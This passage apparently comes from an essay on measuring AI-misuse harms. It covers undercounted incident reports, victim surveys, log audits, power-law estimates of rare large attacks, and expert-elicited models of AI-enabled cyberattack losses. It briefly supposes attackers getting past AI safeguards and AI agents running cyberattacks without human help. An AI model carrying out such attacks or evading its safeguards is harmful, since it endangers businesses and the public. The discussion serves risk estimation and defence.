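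The same rule applies to years. If nobody has recorded a kind of attack in three years, the rate could still be as high as one a year (3 ÷ 3). If investigators would recognise AI's role in only half of such attacks, the rate could be as high as two a year. The calculation also assumes that the rate was constant, which is doubtful if models became far more capable over the three years.

### Surveys and log audits

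Random samples avoid the main weakness of reports because the researcher chooses whom to ask instead of waiting for people to come forward. A victim survey can therefore find people who told nobody. If 100 of 20,000 adults surveyed say they lost money to an impersonation scam in the past year, the estimate is 0.5%, with a margin of about 0.1 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a doubling but not a 10% rise.

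When a harm is rare, a few mistaken answers can distort the estimate a lot. If one person in 500 wrongly says yes, perhaps because the scam happened two years ago, the survey gains about 40 false victims and the estimate rises from 0.5% to 0.7%. Surveys also measure total impersonation fraud much better than AI's share of it.

Surveys can also show what share of victims never complain to the authorities. Mengesha and colleagues cite 2021 research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. They apply this rate to a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received roughly 62,000 complaints about it in 2025, which they multiply by about 20 to estimate 1.24 million victims.

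That figure is uncertain. The average loss in those complaints was about $117,000, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than people who overpay for a useless diet pill, which would make the multiplier too high. But the 4.8% includes complaints to any agency, and not all of them reach the FBI, which would make it too low. It is also unclear how many of the frauds used deepfakes. Only about 4,400 of that year's investment fraud complaints, with losses of $632 million, mentioned AI at all.

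An audit of a company's logs can find misuse that no victim noticed. It should cover accounts that the company's detection system flagged and accounts it didn't. In an invented example, a company has a million accounts and has flagged 10,000 of them.

| | Accounts | Auditors read | Misuse found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 495 |

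The detection system caught about 4,000 of 4,495 misusers, or 89%. This rate is uncertain because the second row has only five cases. The true number of unflagged misusers could plausibly be anywhere from about 160 to 1,150, which puts the detection rate between 78% and 96%. Reading only the flagged accounts would have shown that 60% of the flags were wrong, but not how many misusers the system missed.

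Such an audit gives researchers a capture probability they can use for weighting, but only for one company's service. It can't cover models that people run privately, and auditors who see only a conversation may not be able to tell whether the user is writing fiction or planning real harm.

Companies can already produce rates from their own data. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by the end of that year, so that is well over a million people a week. A search of the AI Incident Database found 12 entries for all of 2025 in which a chatbot responded harmfully to such users. Neither number counts misuse, and they measure different things, but the comparison shows how little of what happens in private reaches a database built from news reports.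 OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures for such rare conversations. A similar rate for attempted fraud would have the same weakness but would still be useful.

### One attack larger than all the others

The methods so far estimate the number of events, but total harm may depend mostly on a few very large ones. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was ten times the total losses in the AI-related investment fraud complaints the FBI received in 2025. An estimate of the average loss based on earlier cases would have been far too low.

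Terrorism has the same pattern. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) examined whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier or could be expected from the record of smaller attacks. It used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. By its count, the attack on New York killed 2,749 people, and the next largest, in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

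They first removed the New York attack from the data. Then they drew a random sample from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to those that killed at least ten people, and used the curve to calculate the chance of at least one attack as large as the one they had removed. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

One of the curves was a power law. In the fitted version, each tenfold increase in the number of people killed makes attacks at least that deadly about 25 times rarer. That is a slow decline compared with human height, where nobody is ten times taller than average. Two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, fall faster for the largest attacks. All three fitted the data about equally well.

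| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval | Forecast for 2012–2021, at 2,000 deadly attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 20–41% | 46% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 31% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% | 19% |

A version of the power law that also let the ten-death threshold vary gave 35%, so the published range is 11 to 35%. At any of these estimates, an attack of that size was unlikely in a given year but not a freak event.

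The chance for the whole period follows from the chance q that any one deadly attack is that large:

chance of at least one in n attacks = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Under the power law, q is about 27 in a million, which gives 30% over 13,274 attacks. Under the log-normal, q is 9 in a million, which gives 11%. Even this many attacks were not enough to determine which value of q was right, because almost all of them were far too small to show the curve's shape at 2,749 deaths.

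The estimate also depends on how attacks are grouped. When Clauset and Woodard fitted separate curves for different weapons and combined them, it rose to 56%. Their forecasts also depend heavily on how many attacks there will be. With 400 deadly attacks a year, the chance for the decade was 4 to 12%, and with 10,000 it was 64 to 94%. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published reply, notes this spread and objects that the rate of attacks can fluctuate greatly within a few years. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) reports that discussants also questioned whether analysts can treat attacks as independent draws from a single unchanging distribution.

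Some evidence supports Clauset and Woodard's view. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, yet the share that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. If the same processes produce small and large attacks, small ones provide some information about large ones, and reducing the total number of attacks should reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

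The case for extrapolating from smaller incidents to larger ones is weak when applied to AI misuse as a whole. Voice-cloning scams and biological attacks need different people, skills and materials, so ten thousand more scam reports would hardly change a sensible estimate of the risk from biological weapons. Extrapolation is more reasonable within one type of crime, such as theft from cryptocurrency exchanges, provided that researchers fit several curves to the data and publish all the results.

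Past data also reflect the defences of the time. Clauset and Woodard note that their data include only attacks that occurred and leave out foiled plots, such as the one against transatlantic airliners in 2006. Their probabilities therefore hold only if prevention continues to work about as well as before.

### What goes into a model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Since incident records can't supply a risk estimate alone, some researchers combine them with tests of AI models and the judgement of experts. The most detailed public attempt comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models, each for one type of attacker, target and method, such as ransomware against small businesses. Each estimates expected losses per year:

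expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Researchers estimate each factor first without AI and then with it. Because the factors are multiplied together, modest increases in each can greatly raise the expected loss. In an invented example, 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause a loss of $200,000 per success, for an expected annual loss of $10 million. If AI raises these figures to 60 gangs, 30 attempts, 8% and $250,000, the expected loss is $36 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so if each of the four factors is 50% too high, the estimate is about five times the true figure.

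| Input | Where Murray and colleagues get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All four factors without AI | Incident and crime data, security companies' reports and case studies, with an expert's review | Failed attacks seldom become public; much of the data is two to three years old |
| What AI can do | Scores on two tests, Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws) | Neither covers social engineering, which phishing depends on |
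| How much that ability changes each factor | Nine human experts for one model; simulated experts for the other eight | No data exist to check the answers |
| Whether attackers can get past an AI's safeguards | Assumed | Overstates the risk if safeguards work |
| How defenders respond | Left out | Overstates the risk if defenders use AI well |

The third row matters most because a test score shows that a model can solve a certain puzzle, but someone still has to judge how many more businesses would lose money as a result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, compares this with the nuclear industry's use of expert judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated the factors separately, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then revised their numbers. The model of ransomware against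 small businesses alone required 50 estimates from each expert. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

To cover the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary security experts. On the one model both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is a poor reason to trust them because the same language model played all five.

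In the models, the best AI available in October 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI would hinder a skilled attacker, and partly to a statistical artefact. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed the rare large losses and so lowered the average. A reader who saw only the final chart might have concluded that AI reduces the risk from espionage, without knowing about these explanations.

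The researchers rightly say that nobody should use their exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for showing where people disagree. If two analysts' estimates of total risk differ tenfold, they can check whether they disagree about the number of gangs or the chance of success, and then look for evidence on that point. Incident data could settle some of these disagreements, especially if companies published failed attempts.

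*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) presents another model of this kind, which also counts only the harm that AI adds and sets the benefit to defenders at zero. The paper recommends estimating AI's effects from controlled tests, expert judgement and historical evidence of abuse, and calls for independent audits of how often people get past safeguards.

Some developers need risk estimates because they have set themselves numerical limits. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects the few examples. Magic, an AI coding company, used a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks, and an early OpenAI framework proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity, a threshold the company later dropped. Both measure uplift, so a count of incidents can't show whether a model has crossed either threshold. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage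 from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Incident records could show such a catastrophe only after it had happened.

### Can last year's cases forecast next year's?

Past incidents can inform a risk estimate because most of what determines harm changes slowly. Mengesha and colleagues cite Verizon's assessment that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up well-known techniques. If so, older data on which businesses criminals attack and what a breach costs are still informative, even if the number of attacks changes. Clauset and Woodard found that the distribution of terrorist attack sizes kept roughly the same shape for 40 years, through the end of the Cold War and the spread of suicide bombing. Forecasters who ignore such patterns have to rely on imagination, which has its own biases.

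The case against relying on incident counts is that AI's abilities have changed faster than anyone can collect data. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 to 60% in autumn 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that newer models are better still at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some developers' tests can no longer rule out a "high" risk of misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That warning is about potential misuse, so it could not have come from incident records, which cover only misuse that has already happened.

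The number of attacks may also stop depending on the number of offenders. Most models treat extra attacks as a percentage added to the historical number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses such a model, but concedes that if AI agents ran attacks without human help, the number might depend on the AI's abilities instead. The paper's estimates would then be too low. Japan's surge of breach reports in October 2026 may have been an early example of this change, though AI's role in it is unproven.

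Forecasters therefore have to choose between five years of data, which include plenty of cases but mostly from when AI was weaker, and the past three months of data, which are current but include too few cases. Murray and colleagues warn that data more than a year old may be out of date, but they use several years of it because so little data is available.

The best approach is to choose the evidence for each input separately. Forecasters can use several years of incidents to estimate losses per breach and identify the usual targets. They should estimate what AI adds from recent tests and log audits, and replace those estimates whenever a much stronger model appears. For common harms such as fraud, a forecast for the next few months should rely mostly on past cases. Past cases should count for very little in forecasting a biological attack, so that forecast will depend mainly on tests and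 expert judgement, which makes it more uncertain.

Incident counts can also test forecasts. If a model predicts that a database will record between 40 and 80 cloned-voice scams next quarter, and the database records 200, either the model is wrong or the database has started to capture a larger share of scams. A victim survey that asked the same questions in both quarters could help show which.
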